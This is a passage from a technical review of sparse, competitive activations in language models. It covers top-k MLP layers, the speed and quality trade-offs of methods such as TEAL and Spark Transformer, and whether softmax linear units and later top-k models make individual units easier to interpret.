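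One can also use sparsity to make the model larger while keeping the number of active weights constant. The best share of active weights is then roughly β/α, or about half. Wang and colleagues use unrounded values to calculate an optimum of 45.58% zeros, for a model with 1.84 times as many weights as it uses per token. By this measure, very strict competition is not the most efficient choice. However, the formula is based on the number of active weights rather than running time, and it describes sparsity in the whole model, not just in MLP units.

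You et al. reached much higher sparsity in the MLP layers. They trained a version of Google's Gemma-2 2B, a model with 2 billion weights, using the original data and procedure. Each MLP layer has 13,824 units, and the top-k rule keeps about 1,106 (8%) of them active. The attention layers also use a top-k rule, so each token attends to at most 256 others. The MLP layers need 72% less arithmetic than those in the original model, and the average benchmark score is 0.9% lower.

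Splitting the input seems to be what keeps the loss of quality small. In a shorter training run, You and colleagues applied their top-k rule to the MLP and attention layers of Gemma-2 without the split. The training loss was notably higher than the dense model's, and the gap was still growing when the run ended. They had introduced the split to save computation and did not expect it to improve quality. In another short test, the model learned about equally well with 5% to 10% of its MLP units active but did worse with 3%.

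The main results are as follows. The speeds are for generating one text at a time, compared with the dense model.

| Method | Model | Zeros | Change in quality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | Mistral-7B | 50% of gate values | accuracy 69.9% → 68.9% | 1.21× |
| TEAL | Llama-3-8B | 40% of inputs to all matrices | accuracy 68.1% → 66.2% | 1.42× |
| TEAL | Llama-3-8B | 50% of inputs to all matrices | accuracy 68.1% → 63.4% | 1.63× |
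| TEAL | Llama-2-13B | 50% of inputs to all matrices | accuracy 62.0% → 60.4% | 1.80× |
| Q-Sparse | several sizes | 40% overall | similar training loss | – |
| Spark Transformer | Gemma-2 2B | 92% of MLP units | average score 0.9% lower | 1.64× on a four-core CPU |

The speeds depend heavily on the hardware. On the faster A100 GPU, TEAL made Llama-3-8B only 1.33 times as fast at 50% zeros. Spark Transformer was 1.25 to 1.40 times as fast on a T4, a small GPU, when the program took advantage of its sparsity. Part of this gain comes from the attention layers, especially with long prompts. The accuracy figures also come from different sets of tasks.

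Google has released a model with this kind of sparsity, Gemma 3n. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* documentation gives a top-k sparsity of 95% for the first ten of the model's 35 layers and none for the other 25. Each layer has 16,384 units, so about 819 are active in each sparse layer. If the processor reads the gate matrices in full, it can skip about 63% of the MLP weights in those ten layers, but only 18% across all 35. The library page *Gemma3n E2B* gives ten sparse layers out of 30 for the smaller E2B version. Gemma 3n introduced several other changes at the same time, so comparing it with earlier Gemma models would not isolate the effect of sparsity.

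### Finding the winners without sorting

The obvious way to find the k largest values is to sort them, but sorting is slow on GPUs and Google's TPUs. For 13,824 units, it takes only roughly 190,000 comparisons, while a dense MLP layer of that size takes 127 million arithmetic operations. But these chips get their speed from large, regular matrix multiplications, and sorting moves numbers in a pattern that depends on their values. When You and colleagues used a standard top-k function designed for TPUs, training became more than ten times slower, even though they allowed the function to miss half of the true winners.

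Their alternative, statistical top-k, estimates the threshold instead. If the d pre-activations of a layer follow a bell curve, about k of them lie above

θ = mean + (standard deviation) × Q(1 − k/d)

where Q converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For 8% winners, Q(0.92) is about 1.41. The layer then subtracts θ from every value and sets negative results to zero. Computing the mean and standard deviation takes only one pass through the values, and the slowdown in training was very small.

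For the six values used earlier, (3.0, −1.0, 2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.5), the mean is 1.33 and the standard deviation 1.47. With k = 2, Q(2/3) is 0.43 and the threshold is 1.97. The output is

(1.03, 0, 0.03, 0, 0, 0.53)

so there are three winners instead of two. With thousands of units, the estimate is much better. You and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but it is loose: for their layers, it guarantees only that the share of winners is within about 24 percentage points of 8% in 95% of cases. In practice, it stayed close to 8% throughout training, because the pre-activations remained roughly bell-shaped.

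The units still compete, since a higher value for one unit usually raises the threshold for the rest. But the subtraction removes the jumps that occur when ordinary top-k replaces one winner with another. In the example, the third unit has only just passed the threshold, so it contributes almost nothing, and its output falls smoothly to zero if its value drops slightly.

### When several tokens share the work

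A server usually generates text for many users at once, so a dense model can read each weight once and use it for every token in the batch. With top-k, each token selects its own units, and the processor must read the weights of every unit selected by at least one token. If each token selected 8% of the units at random, two tokens would need 15% of them, eight tokens 49%, and 32 tokens 93%. Real tokens share more units than random selection would give, but the saving in reads still shrinks as the batch grows.

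You et al. observed this on a 16-core CPU by varying how many prompt tokens the model processed together. Going from one token to two hardly increased Spark Transformer's tokens per second, because the tokens shared few winners. The dense model got faster until it processed eight tokens at a time, when arithmetic became its bottleneck. Spark Transformer kept getting faster until about 64, because each token still skipped the multiplications for its own losing units. Its advantage was therefore greatest for single tokens and for large batches.

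TEAL has to choose one set of inputs for the whole batch, and it keeps those with the largest average size. In one matrix of Llama-2-7B, about 60% of the inputs could be set to zero for a single token, but only 38% for four tokens at the same error.

Wang and colleagues propose a version of Q-Sparse for batches, in which 16 values win in each block of 32 neighbours. This resembles local winner-take-all with more winners, and models trained this way did about as well as models with competition across the whole layer. GPUs can exploit such regular patterns more easily, but Liu and colleagues point out that this helps only if arithmetic, not memory, is the bottleneck.

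Mixture-of-experts models make the selection more regular by activating whole groups of units, called experts. One version of Gemma 4, from 2026, has 26 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion per token. According to its model card on Hugging Face, it runs almost as fast as a model with 4 billion weights. The Spark Transformer paper (You et al.) describes its model as an extreme case of this approach, in which every unit is its own expert.

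### Hardware for two kinds of sparsity

Sparse activations can save more if most of the weights are also zero. If 90% of the activations and 90% of the weights are zero, only about one product in 100 is nonzero. Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad (2021), in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One*, tested how much of this saving an ordinary CPU achieves. They used an optimised Intel library to multiply 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, with 96% zeros in each sparse matrix. With one sparse matrix, the theoretical speed-up was 25 times, but they measured about two. With two sparse matrices, the theoretical speed-up was 625 times, but there was no gain. The processor lost the benefit because it had to keep track of where the nonzero numbers were.

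Complementary Sparsity packs several sparse sets of weights into one dense set. For example, if four units each have nonzero weights on a different quarter of the inputs, their weights exactly fill one row. The hardware multiplies each weight in the row by its input, then adds up the products separately for each unit. A k-winners rule also keeps the activations sparse.

Hunter and colleagues implemented this on FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits, and reported a 110-fold speed-up over an optimised dense network. They used convolutional networks, which are much smaller than current language models and reuse each weight many times per image, so the result does not show that language models could gain as much.

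### Sparse enough to read?

The Spark Transformer paper mentions that active units may correspond to concepts but does not test this. The results for CATS, TEAL and Q-Sparse described above also concern accuracy, loss and speed, not what individual units represent.

A layer sparse enough to save computation can still have many active units to interpret. Spark Transformer has about 1,106 active units per layer, whereas Korznikov and colleagues, who aim for interpretability, allow only eight of 8,192. With over a thousand active units, a feature can easily be spread over dozens of them. The second part of the input can also make an active unit's value negative, so the same unit may push the residual stream in opposite directions for different tokens.

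Gemma 3n has both sparse and dense layers, so researchers could compare how well short descriptions predict the activity of units in the tenth layer, which is sparse, and the eleventh, which is dense. This would be a fairly direct test, but neighbouring layers can differ for other reasons. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with top-k and one without.

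## Did softmax linear units make neurons interpretable, or hide features in the normalisation?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of language models, one with competition between its MLP units and one without, and compared how easy the units were to interpret. The competition came from an activation function called the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which shrinks the activations of weaker units instead of setting them to zero as top-k does.

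### A softer competition

SoLU multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax share:

SoLU(x)_j = x_j × e^(x_j) / (e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_n))

The shares add up to 1, so one unit can gain only at the expense of the others. For the values (3.0, −1.0, 2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.5), the shares are about (0.45, 0.01, 0.17, 0.04, 0.06, 0.27), and the output is

(1.36, −0.01, 0.33, 0.02, 0.06, 0.69)

The first and last units dominate, and they are also the winners under top-2. But all six units remain active, and the weaker ones still receive some gradient. Training can bring the competition closer to winner-take-all by increasing the weights, because softmax depends on the differences between pre-activations. In this example, the last unit's output is about half that of the first. If all six pre-activations were ten times as large, it would be less than 1% of the first unit's output.

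Like top-k, SoLU weakens features spread over many units. In a layer of four units, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), keeping 95% of its size, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), keeping 25%. SoLU shrinks activity more when more units share it.

### How LayerNorm brings back spread features

SoLU on its own made the models considerably worse. They performed like ordinary models that were 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard step that subtracts the mean m of a layer's values for a token and divides by their standard deviation s:

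LN(v)_j = (v_j − m) / s

It usually also applies a learned scale and offset to each unit, which makes no difference to the argument below.

With this addition, SoLU models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion weights performed like ordinary models with 0.95 to 1.05 times as many weights. In most cases, the losses, which ranged from 1.6 to 3, differed by no more than 0.01. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, but there was no general trend across tasks. Training was less than 1% slower.

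However, LayerNorm also cancels part of what SoLU does. If we multiply all the values in a layer by the same positive number α, their mean becomes αm and their standard deviation αs, so α drops out:

LN(αv)_j = (αv_j − αm) / (αs) = LN(v)_j

The softmax denominator is the same for every unit, so it is such a factor. Therefore

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × e^x)

where the multiplication on the right is separate for each unit. The denominator thus has no effect on the model's predictions. It only changes the values that researchers see if they look at the units before LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did. The units still compete, but through the mean and standard deviation in LayerNorm.

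Suppose a layer has eight units. Feature A activates only the first unit, while feature B activates the first four. Both patterns of pre-activations have the same overall size (a vector length of 4):

| Stage | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 4 in unit 1, 0 in the others | 2 in units 1 to 4, 0 in the others |
| After SoLU | 3.55 in unit 1, 0 in the others | 0.44 in units 1 to 4, 0 in the others |
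| After LayerNorm | 2.65 in unit 1, −0.38 in the others | 1 in units 1 to 4, −1 in the others |

SoLU makes the spread pattern about four times smaller than the concentrated one, but LayerNorm then rescales both to the same size again. After SoLU, unit 1 responds to feature B only an eighth as strongly as to feature A, so it looks almost monosemantic. After LayerNorm, whose output the next layer receives, its response to B is 38% of its response to A.

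A spread feature has much less influence when a concentrated one is also present. If another feature gives unit 8 a pre-activation of 4 while B is active, the difference between B's four units and the silent ones after LayerNorm falls from 2 to about 0.2. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Those that line up with single units dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when the first kind is absent.

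### The blinded test

Elhage and colleagues compared randomly sampled units from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, taking 60 from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each size. They also examined 60 units from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, for a total of 660.

The evaluators were members of the research team, but they did not know which model a unit came from. For each unit, they saw about 20 text passages on which it was very active and had one to two minutes to look for a pattern. They marked the unit as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as phrases about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The results were as follows:

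| Model | Units marked as interpretable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 40 layers | about 35% |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, 1 to 40 layers | about 60% |
| LayerNorm only, 16 layers | about halfway between the other two |
| Ordinary, 64 layers | 33% |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, 64 layers | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models is too large and consistent to be due to chance. The gain in the 64-layer model is much smaller, with about 25 of 60 units interpretable instead of 20. Chance alone typically produces differences of around nine percentage points in samples of this size, so this result is compatible with no benefit. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes, but they also say SoLU may work less well in deep models.

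The LayerNorm-only result is also uncertain, for the same reason. If it is accurate, about half of the benefit came from normalisation rather than SoLU. All three evaluators marked about 60% of the SoLU units as interpretable, but one marked only about 20% of the ordinary units as interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two. That evaluator was less willing to ignore small activations.

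In the largest models, Elhage and colleagues split each layer's units across several processors, so they let units compete only within blocks, much as in local winner-take-all. In informal tests, this restriction made little difference to performance or interpretability.

### What the readable units responded to

The SoLU models also made it easier to explore what MLP layers do. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with the first MLP layer of ordinary models, but they quickly understood many of its units in SoLU models. Units in early layers often combined tokens into words or distinguished the meanings of a token. For example, three units responded to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A unit in a middle layer responded to numbers only if they counted people. Units in late layers often helped to spell out words. One was active on "st" and made "rag" more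 likely as the next token, as in "stragglers".

In a one-layer model, the researchers could check an interpretation against the unit's outgoing weights, which show directly which next tokens the unit makes more likely. One unit seemed to detect base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. As one would expect, its weights raised the probability of tokens with mixed upper and lower case and lowered that of common English words. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in the text passages, because it also covers the unit's effect on the model's predictions.

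Some units became more specific in larger models. For example, a small model had one unit for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had separate units for particular hexadecimal characters. A unit's meaning can therefore be clear in a small model and still be split among several units in a larger one.

### What happens at weak activations

The blinded test covered only strong activations, so it could not detect the hidden features that the LayerNorm calculation suggests. To look for them, Elhage and colleagues collected examples at many levels of activation, before and after LayerNorm. Units that seemed interpretable had many more unrelated examples after LayerNorm than before it, especially at low activations.

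Elhage and colleagues studied one of these units in more detail. It seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before. The test was informal and unblinded, but the team found the difference so striking that they believed it was real.

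One would expect this if the network used small activations to represent features spread over many units. But LayerNorm also amplifies noise on tokens for which all the layer's activations are small, so unrelated examples alone do not prove that the small activations are useful. One could test whether they are by setting them to zero before LayerNorm and measuring how much worse the model predicts text.

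Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a unit with a single meaning at strong activations would usually have a single meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to make strong activations monosemantic. They now consider the measure a poor guide for choosing between network designs, though it may still indicate that a unit represents one feature more strongly than others.

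The problem is especially serious for SoLU because it changes which examples count as the strongest. Suppose a unit in a layer of six has a pre-activation of 3.0 on two tokens. On the first token the other five units are at zero, and on the second they have the values from the first example. SoLU gives 2.40 on the first token and 1.36 on the second, so the strongest examples tend to be tokens on which the unit has little competition. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from selecting clearer examples, even though the denominator that causes this selection does not affect the model's output.

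### Is the result evidence for superposition?

Elhage and colleagues interpret the changes in performance as support for the superposition hypothesis. If a network represents more features than it has units, SoLU should reduce performance by suppressing the features that are spread over several units. LayerNorm should then restore performance by amplifying these features. Both predictions were correct. They call this "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemantic units.

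But LayerNorm may have helped for a simpler reason. Early in training, pre-activations are usually small and similar, so SoLU would divide each of them by roughly the number of units. With 3,072 units, the layer would add almost nothing to the residual stream until its weights had grown much larger. LayerNorm corrects the scale immediately, whether or not there is any superposition. Elhage and colleagues originally added it to fix the activation scale and make training easier, and they now attribute "at least part" of the improvement to superposition. The greater harm to larger models fits both explanations, because larger models have both wider layers and more features to represent.

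Multiplying SoLU's output by a fixed number for each layer, instead of applying LayerNorm, could separate the two explanations. This would correct the average scale without further boosting tokens with spread-out activity. If performance recovered, training difficulties would be the better explanation. If it recovered only with LayerNorm, the network would probably need the spread-out activity. Even then, the network would not have to have more features than units, because features in a rotated basis would also be spread across units.

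I therefore treat the performance results as weak evidence for superposition. They are better evidence that a network can perform just as well when its strong activations are easier to interpret, as long as it can use the weak ones differently.

### Later work on SoLU models

Researchers have since used smaller SoLU models to test methods for describing units automatically. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, studied a six-layer model with 3,072 units in each MLP layer. For each unit, they took the 20 passages that activated it most strongly and used ten of them to build a description:

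1. Find the token on which the unit is most active, and shorten the text before it as far as possible while keeping at least half of the activation.
2. Mask the remaining tokens one at a time to see which of them matter.
3. Replace the important tokens with plausible alternatives, and keep the versions that still activate the unit strongly.
4. Combine the results into a graph of the tokens that activate the unit and the contexts they need.

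They then used the graph to predict where the unit would be active in the other ten passages, counting only activations above half of its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted activations that were correct, and recall is the share of actual activations that the graph predicted. The F1 score combines the two and ranges from 0 to 1. The last column shows the better of two simple lookup tables built from the same passages:

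| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the better lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The lower scores in later layers may reflect a limitation of the graphs rather than more polysemantic units. The graphs match exact tokens, so they cannot easily describe an abstract concept that many different words can express. For instance, one unit responded to many unrelated tokens, but only when they were part of a repeated sequence. A list of those tokens makes the unit look polysemantic, even though a single rule explains its responses.

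Other units were polysemantic even at strong activations. One unit's graph had three separate parts, for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase. Foote and colleagues also found 60 pairs of units with nearly the same graph, including one pair split between layers 1 and 4. They suggest that superposition may have spread a feature over both units, or that dropout may have led the network to learn a redundant copy.

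These results cannot show whether SoLU helped, because Foote and colleagues did not test an ordinary model for comparison. They chose SoLU because they expected its units to be easier to describe. Like the blinded test, the study covers only the text that activates each unit most and leaves out weaker activations, as Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *N2G*, an earlier version. Foote and colleagues say that the method also applies to other models, although the graphs may be less complete, whereas *Understanding Large Language Models* claims that it works only for SoLU models.

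*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compares small SoLU and GELU models by stitching, which connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained linear map. Stitching two identical SoLU models worked better than stitching two identical GELU models. The comparison also revealed differences between SoLU and GELU layers that tests on ordinary tasks do not easily detect, so SoLU may change the rest of the network even when benchmark scores are similar.

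There is some evidence that other activation functions can make units easier to describe. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of automatic explanations. These scores measure how well a short description predicts a unit's activity.

Later accounts mostly treat SoLU as a partial failure. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) concludes that it moved polysemanticity into other units and LayerNorm without eliminating it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues, including several members of the SoLU team, gave up on using sparse activations to make language models fully monosemantic and turned to sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues see the LayerNorm problem as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by setting most of its weights to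 zero, because constraining one part may only move the superposition elsewhere.

Hard top-k would prevent LayerNorm from recovering small activations in this way, because losing units output exactly zero and rescaling cannot restore their original values. But the network can still spread a feature over the k winners.

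## What happened when language models were trained with top-k layers?

Since 2025, researchers have trained several small language models in which, unlike in models with SoLU, losing units output exactly zero. Takahashi et al. and Korznikov et al. made top-k a permanent part of the model. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper et al., 2025) used top-k only during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) combined a mild limit on activations with a severe limit on weights.

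| Model | What competes | Winners | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK LM | Coordinates of the residual stream | 64 of 1,024 or 2,048, except in the last two layers | Educational web pages |
| Sparse Transformer | MLP units | 8 of 8,192 in the main model | Children's stories |
| Self-ablating transformer | MLP and attention units | k = 1, 2, 4 or 8, only during training | Children's stories |
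| Weight-sparse transformer | Values throughout the attention and MLP layers | About one in four | Python code |

### Top-k in the residual stream

Takahashi and colleagues trained dense and top-k models with 8, 16 and 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens. The largest have roughly a billion weights. They conclude that top-k "does not materially degrade language-model performance", but the results for their largest pair, with 24 layers and a width of 2,048, don't support this:

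| Test | Dense | Top-k | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out web text | 9.33 | 11.63 | – |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 11.73 | 21.98 | – |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 38.8% | 35.1% | about 0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 64.1% | 32.6% | about 25% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 29.5% | 21.4% | about 25% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 37.5% | 27.9% | 25% |
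| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 53.2% | 52.3% | 50% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25.4% | 27.8% | 25% |

On ARC-Easy, the dense model scored 39 points above guessing and the top-k model only eight. The top-k model did about as well as the dense model on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, but the dense model was hardly better than guessing on those tests, which left little room for a drop. In all six pairs of models, the top-k model scored 19 to 31 points lower than the dense model on ARC-Easy.

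Extra layers also helped the top-k models much less than the dense ones. Going from 8 to 24 layers at a width of 2,048 lowered the dense model's perplexity by 17%, but the top-k model's by only 6%. The 24-layer top-k model predicted text slightly worse than an eight-layer dense model, which had a perplexity of 11.22. A likely reason is that each sparse layer passes on only 64 nonzero numbers per token. The two dense layers at the end relieve this bottleneck. In eight-layer models with a width of 1,024, perplexity was 19.40 with no dense layers, 17.06 with one and 16.13 with two.

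Top-k clearly worsens perplexity, but making the residual stream wider recovers much of the loss. An eight-layer top-k model with a width of 4,096 reached 10.16, compared with 14.67 for a dense model with a width of 1,024. Takahashi and colleagues base their claim of a favourable trade-off partly on such comparisons. Yet the wider model scored only 39.4% on ARC-Easy, while the dense one scored 50.0% despite its higher perplexity. Top-k may harm factual knowledge more than fluency, but the accuracy figures may also contain mistakes. In the paper's appendix, the models with k = 8 and k = 64 have identical scores on all six tests, as do the model with k = 128 and the dense one.

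### Does lower entropy mean clearer units?

To measure how selective a unit is, Takahashi and colleagues added up its activation on each token in the vocabulary. They divided these sums by their total to get shares p_d, and computed the token entropy:

H = −Σ p_d log p_d

As with the SDMLP units, lower entropy means greater selectivity, and a unit that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. In the 24-layer dense models, average entropy was 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers and 8 to 9 near the end. In the sparse layers of the top-k models, it was 6 to 7 throughout. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 9.4 is equivalent to responding equally to about 12,000 tokens, and 6.5 to about 700.

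Zeroing a unit's weak activations can lower its entropy without changing what it has learned, so lower entropy does not show that training produced a more specialised unit. Suppose a unit has a total activation of 4 on one token and 1 on each of six others. Its entropy is 1.75. If stronger units win on those six tokens, the unit's activations there are set to zero and its entropy falls to 0, although its weights are the same. The unit does become more selective in its effect on the model, because its weak responses no longer reach later layers.

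The results suggest that this effect is substantial, since the entropy rises sharply again in the last two layers of the top-k models, which have no top-k. The dense baseline is also weak, because single coordinates have no special role in an ordinary residual stream. Many of those coordinates are also negative, so their shares p_d are not proper probabilities. A simple control would be to keep only the 64 largest coordinates of the trained dense model and measure the entropy again, but Takahashi and colleagues did not do this.

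The lowest entropies in the last sparse layer fell during training, which is some evidence of real specialisation. However, top-k was introduced gradually over the first fifth of training, which may explain part of the fall.

A second measure, semantic entropy, compares the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) of the tokens to which a unit responds most strongly. It is the entropy of the distribution of similarities between pairs of these tokens, and it fell from 4.3–4.4 to 3.0–3.7. It measures how varied the similarities are, not how high they are, so a unit that responds to a few completely unrelated tokens could also score low, because all its similarities would be close to zero.

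Takahashi and colleagues then tested whether single units control what the model writes. They added a constant of 5 to 30 to one unit's activation at every token and had the model continue "Once upon a time". Units they had labelled "history" and "science" led to text on those subjects. The "number" unit produced a string of number words without grammar, and the "work" unit produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and its engines.

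These examples show that some units affect the text in roughly the expected direction. They don't show how common such units are, because the researchers selected units with low semantic entropy and labelled them by hand. Such a large increase in activation also shows only what a unit does at high activation, and the unit may have other meanings at ordinary levels.

In this design, a coordinate of the residual stream keeps its position across layers and training checkpoints, so Takahashi and colleagues could follow coordinate 894, the one for "work". In the first 1,000 training steps, it responded selectively to that word only in the lower layers, but later it did so in almost every layer.

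### Eight active units out of 8,192

Korznikov and colleagues left the residual stream dense and applied top-k to the MLP units. They trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The models combine seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 units per MLP layer, with k = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. This formula fits their losses well:

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × k^(−0.015)

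where M is the number of units in each MLP layer divided by 256, the width of the residual stream. Doubling the number of units lowers the loss by 2.6%, and doubling k lowers it by 1.0%. Reducing k from 64 to 8 raises the loss by 3.2%, which about 2.3 times as many units would offset.

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise this modest factor, but going from a dense layer to k = 8 requires a larger increase in units. Their main model has 8,192 units per layer and a loss of 1.466, which a dense model matches with only 1,024 units per layer. The formula gives a similar ratio, about seven, if we treat the dense layer as k = 1,024. Because finding the winners still requires computing all 8,192 pre-activations, the sparse layer needs about four times as much arithmetic as the dense one.

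The formula is less reliable for much wider models. It predicts that the loss approaches zero as width grows, which is impossible because no model can predict every word of a story. The constant term in the Q-Sparse formula avoids this. Dead units also limit the benefit of width. At k = 8, doubling the width from 8,192 to 16,384 units increases the number of live units by only about 60%. With 16,384 units, even k = 16 leaves 15.7% dead.

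### The AutoInterp score

To measure how well short descriptions fit the units, Korznikov and colleagues used the AutoInterp score. For each of 100 randomly chosen units, the test has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the passages on which the unit is most active and writes a description.
2. It receives 20 new passages. The unit is active in ten of them, chosen so that stronger activations are more likely to appear, and silent in the other ten.
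3. Using only the description, it decides for each passage whether the unit is active.

The score is the share of correct decisions, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | MLP units per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
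| Sparse, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

On average, the descriptions led to about 17 correct answers out of 20 for the sparse model and 12 for the dense model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues call this a 43% improvement. The sparse model's margin over chance was about three and a half times the dense model's. Width alone cannot explain the result, since the dense model with 8,192 units scored only 0.667 (about 13 out of 20), even though it predicts text better than the sparse model.

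Some of the difference may come from how rarely the sparse units are active. With eight winners among 8,192 units, the average unit is active on about 0.1% of tokens. If a unit responds to loud noises, the passages that activate it have almost nothing in common with ten random passages that don't, so even a rough description separates them. If a dense unit is active on a third of all tokens, the passages that activate it may look much like those that don't.

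Testing a description on equal numbers of active and silent passages also hides how often it would be wrong in ordinary text. Suppose a unit is active on 0.1% of tokens, and its description correctly classifies 87% of active tokens and 87% of silent ones. In a text of 100,000 tokens, it would correctly identify 87 active tokens but also mark about 13,000 silent ones as active. Fewer than one in 100 of the tokens it marked as active would be active. The actual rate of false alarms may be much lower, but the score alone is not enough to establish this.

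A high score does not prove that a unit is monosemantic either, because the description of a unit that responds to two unrelated phrases could list both. Counting a dense unit as active only on its strongest 0.1% of tokens would test how much the rarity of activation affects the score. If dense units then scored almost as high as top-k units, top-k would mainly be removing weak activations rather than making units more specialised.

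Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random sparse units by hand and found a specific meaning for each, but they did not inspect dense units for comparison. One sparse unit responds to verbs of planning, another to loud sounds, and a third to the moral at the end of a story. The meanings can be less clear when activation is weak. One unit in the fourth layer is most active on a colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. At about a tenth of its maximum activation, it also responds to the word "it" in "Lily didn't like it". The unit for morals still seems consistent at that level, where it responds to "that" in "learned that".

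All 35 models share the same random seed, which sets the starting weights, and were trained on the data in the same order. The intervals in the table reflect the choice of 100 units, not the variation between training runs. This variation is probably too small to explain a gap of 0.2, but repeated runs could change the exponents in the loss formula. The paper gives an AutoInterp score for only one of its 28 top-k models, so it is unclear how the score depends on k.

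The simplicity of the stories is a more serious limitation. They use a small vocabulary and have similar plots, so 8,192 units per layer may be enough to represent most of their features. General text contains far more features, so a model trained on it would be more likely to use each unit for several features. Korznikov and colleagues write that a model of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

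### Circuits of about twelve units

A circuit is a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the MLP units that lead the model to continue "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", which it does with a probability of 98%. They added units to the circuit step by step and measured two ratios:

F = P_circuit / P_full

C = P_removed / P_full

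P_full is the probability the whole model assigns to "eat". P_circuit is that probability when all MLP units outside the circuit are set to zero, and P_removed is that probability when only the circuit's units are set to zero. A perfect circuit has F = 1 and C = 0.

Eleven units gave F = 0.95 and C = 0.2. Some respond to the words of the prompt, one responds to a character's hunger, and others make "eat" more likely. Pushing the hunger unit strongly in the negative direction made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Across 16 prompts, a median of 12 units reached F = 0.95, and 50 units fell short on only one prompt.

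At most eight units are active in each of the five layers, so the search starts from at most 40 active units per token, not 8,192 candidates. Korznikov and colleagues report that removing 11 random units hardly changes the probability of "eat", but most randomly chosen units are inactive on this prompt. Removing 11 random active units would be a better comparison.

The circuits also leave out attention, which remains intact in these tests, and some are incomplete. For a prompt that ends in "mirror", three units reproduce the prediction, but removing them leaves 90% of its original probability, so other units must also be able to produce it. It is unclear how much smaller top-k makes the circuits without a search in a dense model for comparison.

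Korznikov and colleagues designed the model mainly as a testbed. They used it to study how well SAEs and transcoders recover its units, and what happens when a smaller dense layer imitates a sparse one.

### Competition only during training

Ferrao and colleagues used competition between units as a training aid. They started from a small TinyStories model with eight layers and added weights that compute a relevance score for each MLP and attention unit. A gate lets through only the k units with the highest scores.

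During training, the model processed each text with and without the gates, and the two losses were added. After training, the researchers removed the gates, which left an ordinary transformer. The researchers tried a local version, in which each layer selected its own winners, and a global version, in which a first pass through the whole network determined the winners for all layers.

The gates make a hard selection but use a softmax for the gradient. The softmax's sharpness depends on the gap between the lowest winning score and the highest losing score. For the scores (3.0, −1.0, 2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.5) and k = 2, this gap is 0.5. The softmax gives the winners shares of 0.65 and 0.24 and the highest loser 0.09, so that loser still receives a useful gradient. The published formula also subtracts a threshold from every score, but this cancels out in the softmax.

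To measure how concentrated the model's computation is, Ferrao and colleagues used indirect object identification, a standard test. After "Tom and Anna went to the park. Anna gave a ball to", for example, the model should predict "Tom". They then removed the connections between parts of the model that contributed less than a fixed amount to this prediction and counted the rest:

| k | Perplexity, local | Perplexity, global | Connections left, local | Connections left, global |
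|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 5.73 | 5.73 | 79 | 79 |
| 8 | 6.47 | 6.97 | 36 | 70 |
| 4 | 6.58 | 6.73 | 30 | 41 |
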